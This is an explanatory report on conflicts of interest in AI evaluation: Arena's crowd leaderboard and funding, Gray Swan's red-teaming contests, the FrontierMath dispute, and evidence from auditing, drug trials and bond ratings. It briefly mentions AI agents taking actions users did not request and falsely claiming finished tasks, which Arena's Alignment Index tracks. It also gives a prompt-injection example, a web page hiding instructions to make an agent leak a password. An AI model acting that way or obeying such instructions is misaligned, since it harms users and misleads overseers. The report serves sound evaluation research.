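# Evaluator independence in community-run AI leaderboards and red-teaming competitions

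## What would make an AI leaderboard or contest independent?

A community-run evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) is independent if whoever produces the result has no stake in it and can publish it without the consent of those evaluated. In these evaluations, volunteers and outside competitors supply much of the evidence about how good or how safe a model is. The three main formats are crowd leaderboards, red-teaming contests and bug bounties. On a crowd leaderboard, volunteers vote between the answers of AI models, and a statistical formula turns the votes into a public ranking. In a red-teaming contest, participants compete for prizes or rank by trying to make AI systems break their rules. A bug bounty is a standing offer, usually by the maker of a system, to pay outsiders who report flaws in it.

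The largest crowd leaderboard doesn't meet that definition. It began as Chatbot Arena in 2023, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026, when the company behind it raised $150 million. According to The Information's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, part of the money would go on computing power to run models that the company evaluates for customers such as OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. OpenAI, Google and xAI also have models in the public ranking, so they pay the firm that ranks them against their rivals. The firm now ranks models on more than helpfulness, with an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions of AI agents at work (Arena, 2026). LMArena has promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Its customer list gives outsiders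 a reason to check whether it has kept that promise, but doesn't show that it has broken it.

### How votes become a ranking

The basic unit of a crowd leaderboard is the battle, in which a user votes between the answers of two unnamed models. Someone exercises judgment at every step of the procedure. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the original version, and the company that runs the leaderboard has since changed parts of it.

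1. The organizer chooses which models to admit. An earlier policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, conceded that this decision was "rather ad-hoc" and followed the community's perceived interest. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, restrict the ranking to models the public can use, with an exception for models whose makers commit to a release within two weeks.
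2. The platform, not the visitor, picks the pair. Arena typically gives public models equal chances but adjusts them for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", which leaves room for discretion. LMArena has explained that it shows new models and top-voted models more often.
3. The visitor types any prompt, reads two answers side by side and then picks a winner, calls a tie or rejects both answers as bad. There is no rubric. The names of the models appear only after the vote.
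4. The organizer decides which votes are valid. Votes cast after the names appear do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. In the 2024 system, Chiang and colleagues also removed conversations that mentioned a model or company by name, and they flagged unsafe requests (about 3% of the total) with a tool made by OpenAI, itself an entrant.
5. Software computes the scores. People chose the formula and its corrections, but once they have done so this step is mechanical.
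6. The organizer lists the model once its rating has "stabilized", after at least 1,000 votes. It also decides when to retire old models from battles.

A lab can also enter a private variant, an unreleased version of a model under an anonymous label. Arena's rules let the lab receive the results privately and withdraw the variant before the test is complete. The lab can't stop a test of a model that is already public.

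### The Bradley-Terry model

The formula in the fifth step is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns wins and losses in pairwise comparisons into a strength score for each entrant. If models A and B have scores s_A and s_B on the Arena scale, the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

Only the difference between the scores matters. The 400 and the 1000 that Arena adds to every score put the numbers in the range familiar from chess ratings. Arena describes this change as purely cosmetic.

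For example, *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023) lists GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 points and Claude 2.1 at 1118, a gap of 99. The exponent is −99/400, or about −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.57. GPT-4-Turbo's predicted chance of a win is therefore 1/1.57, or 64%. A gap of 10 points gives only 51.4%. LMSYS, the research organization that published the ranking and then ran the site, counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

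The software estimates the scores by finding the set that makes the votes cast most probable. LMSYS first used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates a rating after each game and so gives recent games more weight. It switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each entrant's strength as fixed and ignores the order of the games. LMSYS made the change because most AI models, unlike chess players, don't change from month to month, and because it had the whole history of games.

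The ranking also rests on the assumption that the reported comparisons are an unbiased sample of those that could have been made. Uneven pairing doesn't necessarily violate this assumption. Chiang and colleagues divided the weight of each vote by the probability of showing that pair, so if the site showed one pair four times as often as another, each vote on it counted a quarter as much. The platform's operators can make this correction because they know the probabilities they used, but they have no such information about results that somebody chose not to publish. Suppose a lab tests two equally good variants, releases the one that scored higher, and that score goes on the leaderboard. The score will be too high on average, even if every voter was honest and pairs were drawn fairly.

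Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena's private tests violated the assumption in this way. Arena replied that it publishes only the score of the model a lab releases, according to the software developer Simon Willison in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). Under its current rules, Arena also marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

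### Contests and bounties

The organizer of a red-teaming contest first chooses which AI systems participants will attack and which behaviors count as breaking the rules. Participants then write attacks, such as a web page with hidden instructions meant to make an AI agent leak a password. Adjudication determines whether each submitted attack counts and for how much. Code can sometimes settle this, for example by checking whether an agent transferred money. In other cases a judge has to read the output and decide, such as when a model refuses but then gives half of a dangerous recipe with an error in it. Large contests can attract more than a million attacks, too many for a panel of people to read, which is a reason to use an AI grader, a language model that scores outputs or submissions. Someone still has to write the grader's instructions and hear appeals.

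The organizer then turns successes into points, and decides how to treat near-copies of an earlier attack and how much extra a hard target is worth. The organizer can leave part of this to a formula. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) reports that RedTeam Arena, a related project, used a method similar to the leaderboard's to rank models, players and target phrases together. A player's rank then depends partly on the formula's estimates of how hard the phrases and models are. The same contest can rank both the attackers and the models they attacked, and the makers of those models care about the model ranking.

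A bug bounty may have no ranking. The company publishes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. An outside researcher finds a possible flaw and reports it privately. Staff of the company, or of a firm it hires, try to reproduce the flaw, check whether someone reported it earlier, rate its severity and set a reward. The company then decides what to repair and, under many programs, whether and when the researcher may talk about it. The company whose product has the flaw, or people it pays, make nearly every judgment apart from the researcher's choice of where to look.

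### Who does what

Five roles recur in AI leaderboards and contests. An entrant is anyone whose work is ranked, rewarded or passed. The organizer sets the rules and runs the event. The grader decides individual cases by a vote, a verdict or a severity rating. The funder pays for the evaluation, and the customer buys or uses its outputs, such as test results or training data. Role overlap means that one person or organization has two or more of these roles.

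| Role | Crowd leaderboard | Red-teaming contest | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant | AI labs | Attackers, and labs whose models they attack | Outside researchers |
| Organizer | The platform | The contest host | The company tested |
| Grader | Volunteer voters | Judges, code or an AI grader | The company, or a firm it hires |
| Funder | Investors, donors, paying labs | Sponsors, which may include the labs | The company |
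| Customer | Labs that buy evaluations | Labs that want the attack data | The company |
| Roles that can meet | Entrant, funder and customer | Entrant, funder and customer; sometimes grader | Organizer, grader, funder and customer |

The leaderboard has the least overlap in grading, because thousands of strangers cast the votes. It has more overlap in decisions about what to test, what to show and what to publish. In a bounty, the company's product is being tested, although the company isn't strictly an entrant.

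### Four kinds of dependence

Payment, including fees, sponsorship, prize money and free use of expensive models, is the most visible way an evaluator can depend on the labs it evaluates. An organizer who expects a lab to renew a contract has something to lose from a result that embarrasses the lab, even if the lab doesn't complain.

Personal and career ties can compromise independence even when no money is involved. A judge may have trained with an entrant or hope to work for the lab under test. Organizers may also have their own work in the competition. The first LMSYS leaderboard, published in *Chatbot Arena: Benchmarking LLMs in the Wild with Elo Ratings* (2023), put Vicuna, a model developed by people associated with LMSYS, in first place.

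Some participants get privileged information. LMSYS's March 2024 policy let labs see their model's rating a day before the public if they asked (LMSYS, 2024). Early notice helps with marketing but can't improve the model, whereas conversation data can. Arena shares such data with labs that test unreleased models, and LMArena said that labs learn from the feedback which phrasing people find more helpful. It also said that about 70% of each month's prompts are fresh, so no model can memorize the test. Fresh prompts address the concern about leaked questions, but a lab with more data could still learn more about voters' tastes.

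Control over publication is the power to stop a result from appearing, and a lab can have it without paying the organizer. For example, labs could already test unreleased models anonymously in March 2024, when Chatbot Arena was still an academic project. A sponsor can also sign away any right to see or veto results in advance, and an organizer who takes a lab's money on those terms may be freer than one who takes no money but must ask permission to publish.

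Openness helps with some of these more than others. LMArena has released the code that computes its rankings, and anyone can run it on the data the company makes public. Critics can check the arithmetic, but they can't recover tests that are missing from the public data.

### Conflict of interest, bias and error

A person has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose by a judgment they make. Their judgments are biased, in the sense that matters for independence, if they favor the interested party more than they would without that interest. A conflict can exist without bias. For example, a bounty manager whose employer saves money on every rejected report may still grade every report correctly. Proving bias requires a comparison, such as one between the grades that interested and disinterested people give to the same submissions.

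Critics of a leaderboard can have a stake in it too. Singh and colleagues disclosed that some of them had entered models from the company Cohere in Arena, and that this experience had prompted their study. The disclosure is a good reason to check their calculations closely, but it doesn't show that the calculations are wrong.

Both ideas differ from ordinary measurement error, which is the gap between a result and the truth that would remain even if nobody had a stake in the result. Part of this error is chance. If a model has 1,000 votes against opponents of equal and known strength, the 95% margin on its score is about 22 points either way, and with 10,000 votes it is about 7. Arena prints a margin beside each score and a range of possible ranks. With margins this size, chance is enough to explain a five-point gap between two labs' models, without assuming any financial influence.

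Other errors don't shrink as votes accumulate. When Arena adjusted its scores for the length and formatting of answers, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Voters' preference for long, tidy answers can cause this distortion even without a conflict of interest. Changes over time can also distort results. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) documents rising standards among Arena's voters. In 2023, LMSYS found a 49-point gap between two versions of GPT-4 and could not at first tell whether people really preferred the older one or whether the mix of users and opponents had changed.

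The printed margins of error don't cover errors of this sort. Even when the errors are innocent, a lab with a stake in the ranking can exploit them. If it knows that voters like bulleted lists, it can train its model to write them.

### Why insiders grade

Letting only disinterested people judge nearly works for everyday chat. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But a volunteer community often needs insiders. Few people can tell whether a chemical procedure would work, or whether an attack is new or a variation on an old one, and many of those who can either work for a lab, hope to, or compete in the same contests. In a bounty, the company may be the only party with the logs that show what happened. LMArena makes a related point about its own voters, who it says include subject experts "you can't hire through labeling firms".

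The value of an insider's knowledge depends on the number of judges. In a hypothetical contest scored out of 100, insiders err at random by about 5 points each and all lean 3 points toward their friends, while outsiders have no lean but err by about 10 points. The expected squared error of a panel's average is the square of the shared lean plus the random part divided by the number of judges. For a single judge, that is 9 + 25 = 34 for the insider and 100 for the outsider, so the biased insider is a much better choice. Adding judges reduces the random part but not the lean. Insiders are still slightly more accurate with eight judges, but outsiders are more accurate with nine or more. The model assumes that judges err independently, but any organizer faces the same tradeoff. A leaderboard with thousands of voters can rely on amateurs, while a contest with three judges may get worse verdicts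 if it excludes everyone with a stake.

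## Who pays the organizers, and who is connected to whom?

Arena grew out of an effort by students to show that their own model was good. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Wei-Lin Chiang, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and fellow students built an open chatbot called Vicuna by training Meta's LLaMA model on conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and posted on a public forum. A group at Stanford had a similar chatbot. Chiang recalled with a laugh that the students wanted to prove "that Berkeley is better than Stanford", according to *In The Arena*, Quinn's profile on the website of Felicis, a venture capital firm that has invested in Arena.

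The LMSYS organizers first had ChatGPT judge the models' answers, then decided this wasn't rigorous enough and asked people to vote instead. The site collected 30,000 votes in its first month. The organizers had their own entrant, Vicuna, before they had any money at stake. Vicuna initially ranked first but lost that place within weeks, when LMSYS added GPT-4 and other commercial models, so any favoritism didn't keep it there for long.

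Arena's team attracted some of its earliest voters with Amazon gift cards that it handed out on campus, according to TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Anastasios Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive. Use then fell to about 30 people a day before it recovered. Arena no longer pays voters because it believes payment would attract people with no real interest in the answers.

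In spring 2024, OpenAI researchers brought an unreleased model to Arena for testing. Angelopoulos told Quinn that traffic rose about tenfold when OpenAI released the model, and that many of the new users stayed. "They actually cared about us," Chiang said of OpenAI. Such arrangements make Arena dependent on the labs even if they pay nothing, because people visit the site partly for free access to new models, which only the labs can supply.

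The academic project also received some corporate money. A TechCrunch report, copied by Techcom, lists earlier grants and donations from Kaggle, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Together AI, a company that sells access to open models. Kaggle is owned by Google, one of the entrants, so an entrant's subsidiary was helping to fund the ranking before the company was formed.

### From project to company

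Angelopoulos, Chiang and their adviser Ion Stoica incorporated the company in April 2025. Angelopoulos told Quinn the choice was "existential", because a university project couldn't hire the people or raise the money the site needed. LMArena said at the time that its leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". It hadn't settled on a business model, but it expected AI companies to want its evaluation services.

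Stoica, who became chairman, also co-founded the data company Databricks. Chatbot Arena ranked DBRX, a language model Databricks released in 2024. DBRX never came near the top, and nobody has produced evidence that the connection affected its score.

Investors have since put $450 million into the company in three rounds. LMArena named the investors in the first two rounds. The list for the third comes from HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The valuation for the first round is an estimate from a Reuters report that the company's value had tripled by January 2026.

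| Round | Raised | Valuation | Lead investors | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About $0.6 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments | Lightspeed, Laude Ventures, Felicis, Kleiner Perkins, The House Fund |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments | Andreessen Horowitz, The House Fund, LDVP, Kleiner Perkins, Lightspeed, Laude Ventures |
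| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures | Salesforce Ventures, 01 Advisors, Dell Technologies Capital, Endeavor Catalyst, Andreessen Horowitz, Felicis, AMP PBC, QuantumLight, The House Fund |

The company began earning revenue in September 2025, when it launched a paid service called AI Evaluations. The service's annualized revenue reached $30 million by December (roughly $2.5 million a month) and $100 million by June 2026 (roughly $8.3 million a month), according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In *Benchmarking and Advancing the Progress of All AI Models*, the announcement of Felicis's investment, Senkut, Deng and colleagues described the company as "on track to exceed $25M in revenue by year-end". That figure was probably annualized too, since the product had been on sale for only a few months.

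Angelopoulos has acknowledged that Arena's income isn't recurring in the usual sense, because customers pay for what they use. A lab that is unhappy with Arena can order less the next month without having to cancel a contract.

### What labs buy and what they get free

A lab that buys AI Evaluations gets a detailed report on its model, a committed delivery date, and samples of the underlying user feedback so it can check the findings. The report breaks down performance by area, such as mathematics, coding, following instructions and long conversations. TBPN Digest reports a comparison to a "full body scan" for a model. LMArena says labs also want "diverse, fresh, and expert-level data".

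Angelopoulos has said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, companies that supply human judgments that labs use to refine their models. Arena sets the public test and also sells labs information that can help them do better on it.

Labs get several benefits from Arena without paying. Arena ranks publicly available models for free, and labs including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cite the rankings when they launch models, as The Next Web noted. Anyone can use the conversations and votes that Arena makes public. Labs can also test private variants, and Arena gives them some of the resulting conversations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists no price for these tests and lets every provider test several variants "subject to our system's constraints". The policy doesn't make clear where free testing ends and the paid service begins,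 or how Arena allocates capacity when demand exceeds it. LMArena promised "flexible pricing" on the paid service for open-weight models and nonprofit institutions.

### Are the labs customers or investors?

The Information reported that OpenAI and Google are customers of Arena, which says its income comes from sales to "enterprises, model labs, and developers."

The claim that labs are also investors in Arena seems to be a mistake. It comes from a machine-written summary of Equity's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (2026), a TechCrunch podcast interview with the founders. The summary lists OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google as backers, but it also gets Chiang's name wrong ("Wayland Shang") and elsewhere treats labs and investors as separate groups. None of the four companies is among the named investors in any of the three rounds. The lists are incomplete (the first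 ends with "and others"), so a small undisclosed stake is possible, but it would be odd for everyone to omit an investment by OpenAI or Google in the firm that ranks its models.

Anthropic's relationship with Arena is less clear than Google's or OpenAI's. It has supplied models for the public to compare, but neither Arena's statements nor The Information's list identifies it as a customer.

The indirect financial ties are easier to establish. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI. Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion funding round for Anthropic in March 2025. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Mistral and xAI, and Salesforce Ventures has backed Anthropic and Cohere. Arena ranks models from all of these labs. Peter Deng, a partner at Felicis who previously ran consumer products at OpenAI, joined Arena's board as an observer, which normally means attending meetings without a vote.

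These investors don't all want the same winner, so they are less likely to push together for one lab. But their stakes weaken a common defense of Arena, that its owners have a reason to prevent bias because it would ruin the company. An owner has less reason to prevent bias if its shares in a lab are worth far more than its shares in Arena. There is no evidence that any investor has tried to influence a score.

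### What the neutrality promise excludes

The founders respond that money never affects the public ranking. According to the Equity summary, companies can't pay for placement or removal, and any publicly scored model must be the same one its maker released. Web Directions' *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, a set of notes on another interview with Angelopoulos, describes the leaderboard as a "charity" and a loss leader, which the company runs at a loss to attract business. Angelopoulos has also argued that even a nine-figure payment for first place wouldn't be worth taking, because the company would have nothing to sell if people stopped trusting the ranking.

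This is quite a strong argument against outright fraud. Suppose a secret favor would save a $10 million contract, and exposure would wipe out the full $3.1 billion valuation. The favor would be worth the risk only if the chance of exposure were below about 0.3%. Exposure might destroy less than the full value, and employees might not think like shareholders, but the argument holds even if the expected loss is much smaller. Arena releases only a fraction of its votes for outsiders to check, so a subtle change to one score might escape notice, though a crude one would be risky.

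The argument is much weaker for decisions that nobody would call fraud. In *Investing in LMArena*, which announced Andreessen Horowitz's investment, Midha (2025) lists "maintaining neutrality under commercial pressure" among LMArena's substantial challenges. An organizer could keep a promise not to sell ranks and still be influenced in at least four ways.

- **Better information for paying labs.** A lab might learn from a paid report that its model loses coding battles because it gives too little explanation. It fixes this, and the next version climbs. Nobody has altered a score, yet the payment has affected the ranking. If the new answers are more useful, that is what evaluation is for. If they merely suit the tastes of Arena's voters, the ranking now overstates the model's quality.
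- **Rules that apply to everyone but help some models more.** Arena's correction for length and formatting lowered some models from OpenAI and xAI, both later named as customers. This is mild evidence in Arena's favor. But the organizers developed the correction before they had a product to sell, so it says little about how they would treat a customer now.
- **Exposure.** Arena's weighting should keep the extra battles it gives new and leading models from raising their scores, but a model in more battles still gets a narrower margin of error, and its maker may get more data. Arena can also retire models from battles, for instance when rivals offer cheaper and better ones. It keeps a public list of those it has retired.
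- **The choice of what to measure.** Arena released its Alignment Index alongside the October 2026 funding round. The index covers actions that users didn't ask for, false attributions, and false claims to have finished a task. Someone at Arena has to define these failures, which takes more judgment than counting votes.

The index's first results reveal little about bias. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, is a known customer, but its models may simply have behaved better. To test for favoritism, an outside group would need to score the same sessions without knowing which lab made each model.

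There is ample evidence of ties involving Arena, but no evidence that anyone has bought a score. Singh and colleagues' complaint about private variants concerns unequal access and selective disclosure, not bribery.

Competition might push Arena to keep its rankings impartial if customers could easily switch to another evaluator. Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* argues that buyers of AI evaluations can switch quickly if they suspect that commercial ties shape a ranking. But The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Arena had no direct competitor left. Yupp, another startup that asked the public to pick between models, had closed in March after raising $33 million in a deal led by the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz.

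### Other leaderboards

Like Arena, Design Arena sells to the labs it ranks. It runs a crowd leaderboard for the websites, images and other designs that models produce. Sacra, a research firm that studies private companies, identifies the ranked labs as Design Arena's main paying customers. They pay to add models, see how their models perform and license data. Design Arena says it pairs models at random, hides their names, publishes their settings and marks scores with few votes as preliminary. These measures make it harder to favor a customer in an individual battle, but they don't reduce Design Arena's financial dependence on a few labs, which may be greater than Arena's. Sacra describes a conflict of interest but doesn't report any ranking that changed because of it.

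Scale AI has the most direct ownership tie to an AI lab. It sells training data to labs and publishes leaderboards. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for a non-voting 49% stake, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI. Three months later Scale launched SEAL Showdown, a crowd leaderboard that ranks models for different regions, professions and age groups. The voters come from Scale's pool of contributors in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). A Scale product manager said that participation was voluntary and unpaid, and that contributors valued free access to expensive models.

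Meta thus owns almost half of a company that ranks its models, and the people who vote in those rankings may also depend on Scale for paid work. Meta's lack of voting rights limits its formal control, but it still gains if Scale does well. No public evidence shows that Scale has favored Meta's models. Scale also has a commercial reason not to, since other labs have little reason to buy data from a company they regard as Meta's agent.

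Google bought Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions, in 2017. In August 2025 Kaggle and Google DeepMind opened Game Arena, where AI models, including Google's, play games such as chess against each other. OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess tournament, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished third. One tournament can't establish that Kaggle is neutral, but the format helps. Because no one has to judge a checkmate, Google can influence the results only through earlier decisions, such as which games to include and how to present the board to a model.

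LiveBench similarly limits the grader's discretion by scoring answers against known solutions instead of asking people or an AI grader for an opinion. It also replaces its questions regularly. Abacus.AI, which sells access to many AI models, developed LiveBench with academic researchers. The company has also released its own models, including the Dracarys series, so it can be both an organizer and an entrant. It could in principle choose questions that suit its own models, or train those models on questions before publication. Nobody has shown that it did either, and its models have not been serious contenders for first place.

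### Gray Swan's two businesses

Gray Swan, an AI security company with roots at Carnegie Mellon University, is the main example of overlapping roles in red-teaming contests. It runs public contests in which participants have attacked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and all three companies have helped fund the prizes. It also sells tools and services for testing AI systems and protecting them from attack. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of the committee that oversees the lab's safety decisions.

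The two businesses create opposite incentives. A company that wants labs to sponsor its next contest has a reason to go easy on their models, while one that sells protection against attacks benefits when attacks succeed, because they help sell its products. These pressures might partly cancel out in a contest's overall findings, but not necessarily in a comparison between labs, since an organizer could exaggerate the general danger and still favor a particular sponsor.

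That possibility became more important in December 2026, when Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of how different labs' models do on the company's own safety tests. Contests mainly reward attackers, but the tracker shows which models do better or worse, and some of those models' makers have funded Gray Swan's contests. Kolter's seat at OpenAI adds a personal tie to the financial ones. These ties are evidence of a conflict of interest, but there is no public evidence that a sponsorship, a sale or Kolter's position has changed a result.

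### The FrontierMath dispute

The dispute over FrontierMath arose because, unlike in the cases above, outsiders couldn't learn of the main ties while they were using the results. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research group, announced in November 2024. Epoch had paid mathematicians to write the problems, and it kept most of the problems secret so that labs couldn't train models on the answers.

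On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had supported the project. In January 2025, a contributor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known of OpenAI's role when they wrote their problems. Some might have refused to take part or asked for different terms if they had known a lab was paying.

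The complaint was about access as well as funding, because OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions and its competitors could not. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency toward contributors a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set from OpenAI to check the results.

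When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The gap between this and OpenAI's higher December result has more ordinary explanations than cheating, though some readers took it as proof that OpenAI had cheated. OpenAI had released a different version of o3 from the one it tested in December, its own test probably used more computing power, and the two tests covered different sets of problems. A smaller gap wouldn't have settled whether OpenAI had trained on the answers, because a model that had memorized them would have done well in both tests. A better check is to compare a model's results on the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see with its results on equally hard problems whose solutions OpenAI couldn't see.

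FrontierMath is therefore a proven case of undisclosed sponsorship and unequal access, but not of a falsified score. The secrecy still harmed contributors, who couldn't choose whether to do work that would benefit OpenAI, and readers, who had no reason in the first weeks after the launch to ask whether one of the labs had seen the answers.

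## How much do ties and payment change judgments where this has been measured?

There are few direct estimates of how much a tie like the one between OpenAI and Epoch AI changes results in AI leaderboards and contests. Such an estimate requires comparing judgments of the same thing by people with and without a stake in it. Economists and other researchers have done this for factories, drugs, bonds, grant applications and sports. The effects they found range from invented pollution data to a difference of about a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale.

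### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on payment comes from a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, and each plant hired and paid its own. Under existing rules against abuse, for example, an auditor could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its license for inaccurate reports.

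The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly moved about half of them to a reformed system.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The research team, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees (about $900) |
| Back-checks | None, until a surprise round at the end | A random 20% of readings, throughout |
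| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees ran from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate |

In a back-check, staff from an independent engineering college visited the plant unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the second year they back-checked plants in both groups, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions.

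Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only about a fifth of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, audits showed compliance 29 percentage points more often than back-checks. The reform cut this false reporting by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

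About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the control group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were also the plants the regulator punished most severely.

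The trial's main weakness as evidence about payment is that it changed four things at once, so nobody can say how much would have improved if the central fund had paid the auditors and nobody had checked their work. Checking seems to have mattered in its own right, since reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors in the usual system became more accurate after a surprise back-check at one of their plants. Plants in the usual system also paid less for an audit than the tests should have cost, so some auditors probably never took the readings. The trial does establish that auditors chosen and paid by their clients can produce largely fictional reports, even with rotation rules and the threat of losing a license, and that the same firms do much better under different terms.

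### Drug trials

Medicine has far more data on sponsorship, though little of it comes from experiments. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review published by the medical evidence organization Cochrane, pooled 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

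In company-funded studies, the conclusions matched the results less often than in other studies. Standard checks of method wouldn't have caught this, because company-funded studies did about as well as others on most of those checks, and better on blinding, which means hiding who received which treatment.

Companies could be getting the results in the Cochrane figures by paying to test drugs they already expect to work, or by picking weak competitors to test them against. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth funded fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

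Across 509 published trials, a drug's average advantage over the placebo or the weakest treatment in its trial was 0.35 standard deviations. Its maker's involvement added 0.17, about half that average. Involvement includes authors' ties to the company as well as direct funding. The effect was larger still when comparing trials funded by rival companies, which had reason to favor different drugs.

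Most of the sponsorship effect came from selective publication. The trials looked similar in length, dosage and patients, but those with results favorable to the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was smaller after medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Funders were not assigned at random, so hidden differences in design could explain part of the gap. Psychiatric drugs may also be unusual because a clinician has to rate the patient's condition.

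The pattern may persist. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those funded jointly by industry and others. These figures are weaker evidence than Oostrom's because heavily cited trials are likely to be successes whoever funds them.

### Bond ratings

A credit rating agency has a business rather like Arena's, because it publishes ratings that investors rely on and earns money from the companies it rates. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974, when it began charging bond issuers instead, as Moody's had done since 1970. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it charged investors, and they rose to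 the same level after it switched. The increase occurred only among bonds expected to bring larger fees or with weaker credit, where an agency would gain most from rating generously.

Ratings can be higher without being worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, compared with agencies paid by investors. One possible reason is that issuers share more information with an agency they have hired. This finding is compatible with a link between fees and leniency, since fees might pay for better research in general and still buy some leniency on doubtful bonds. Better information alone can't easily explain that link, but the whole comparison rests on one agency's change of policy, so it can't settle the matter.

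A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, summarized by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The gap was larger when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake, which suggests that payment by issuers makes ratings more lenient. Ratings paid for by investors can also be biased, toward the positions those clients hold, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated shareholders, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018).

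Ownership can have a similar effect without any fee. From 2001 to 2010, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which these two shareholders had important investments more favorably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment. This is the closest measured parallel to Arena's investors, several of which also own stakes in labs that Arena ranks. The finding doesn't show that these investors influence Arena's scores, but it makes the concern more than hypothetical. The study needed a second agency rating the same bonds as a benchmark, and Arena has no direct competitor of comparable size to provide one.

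### Colleagues and famous names

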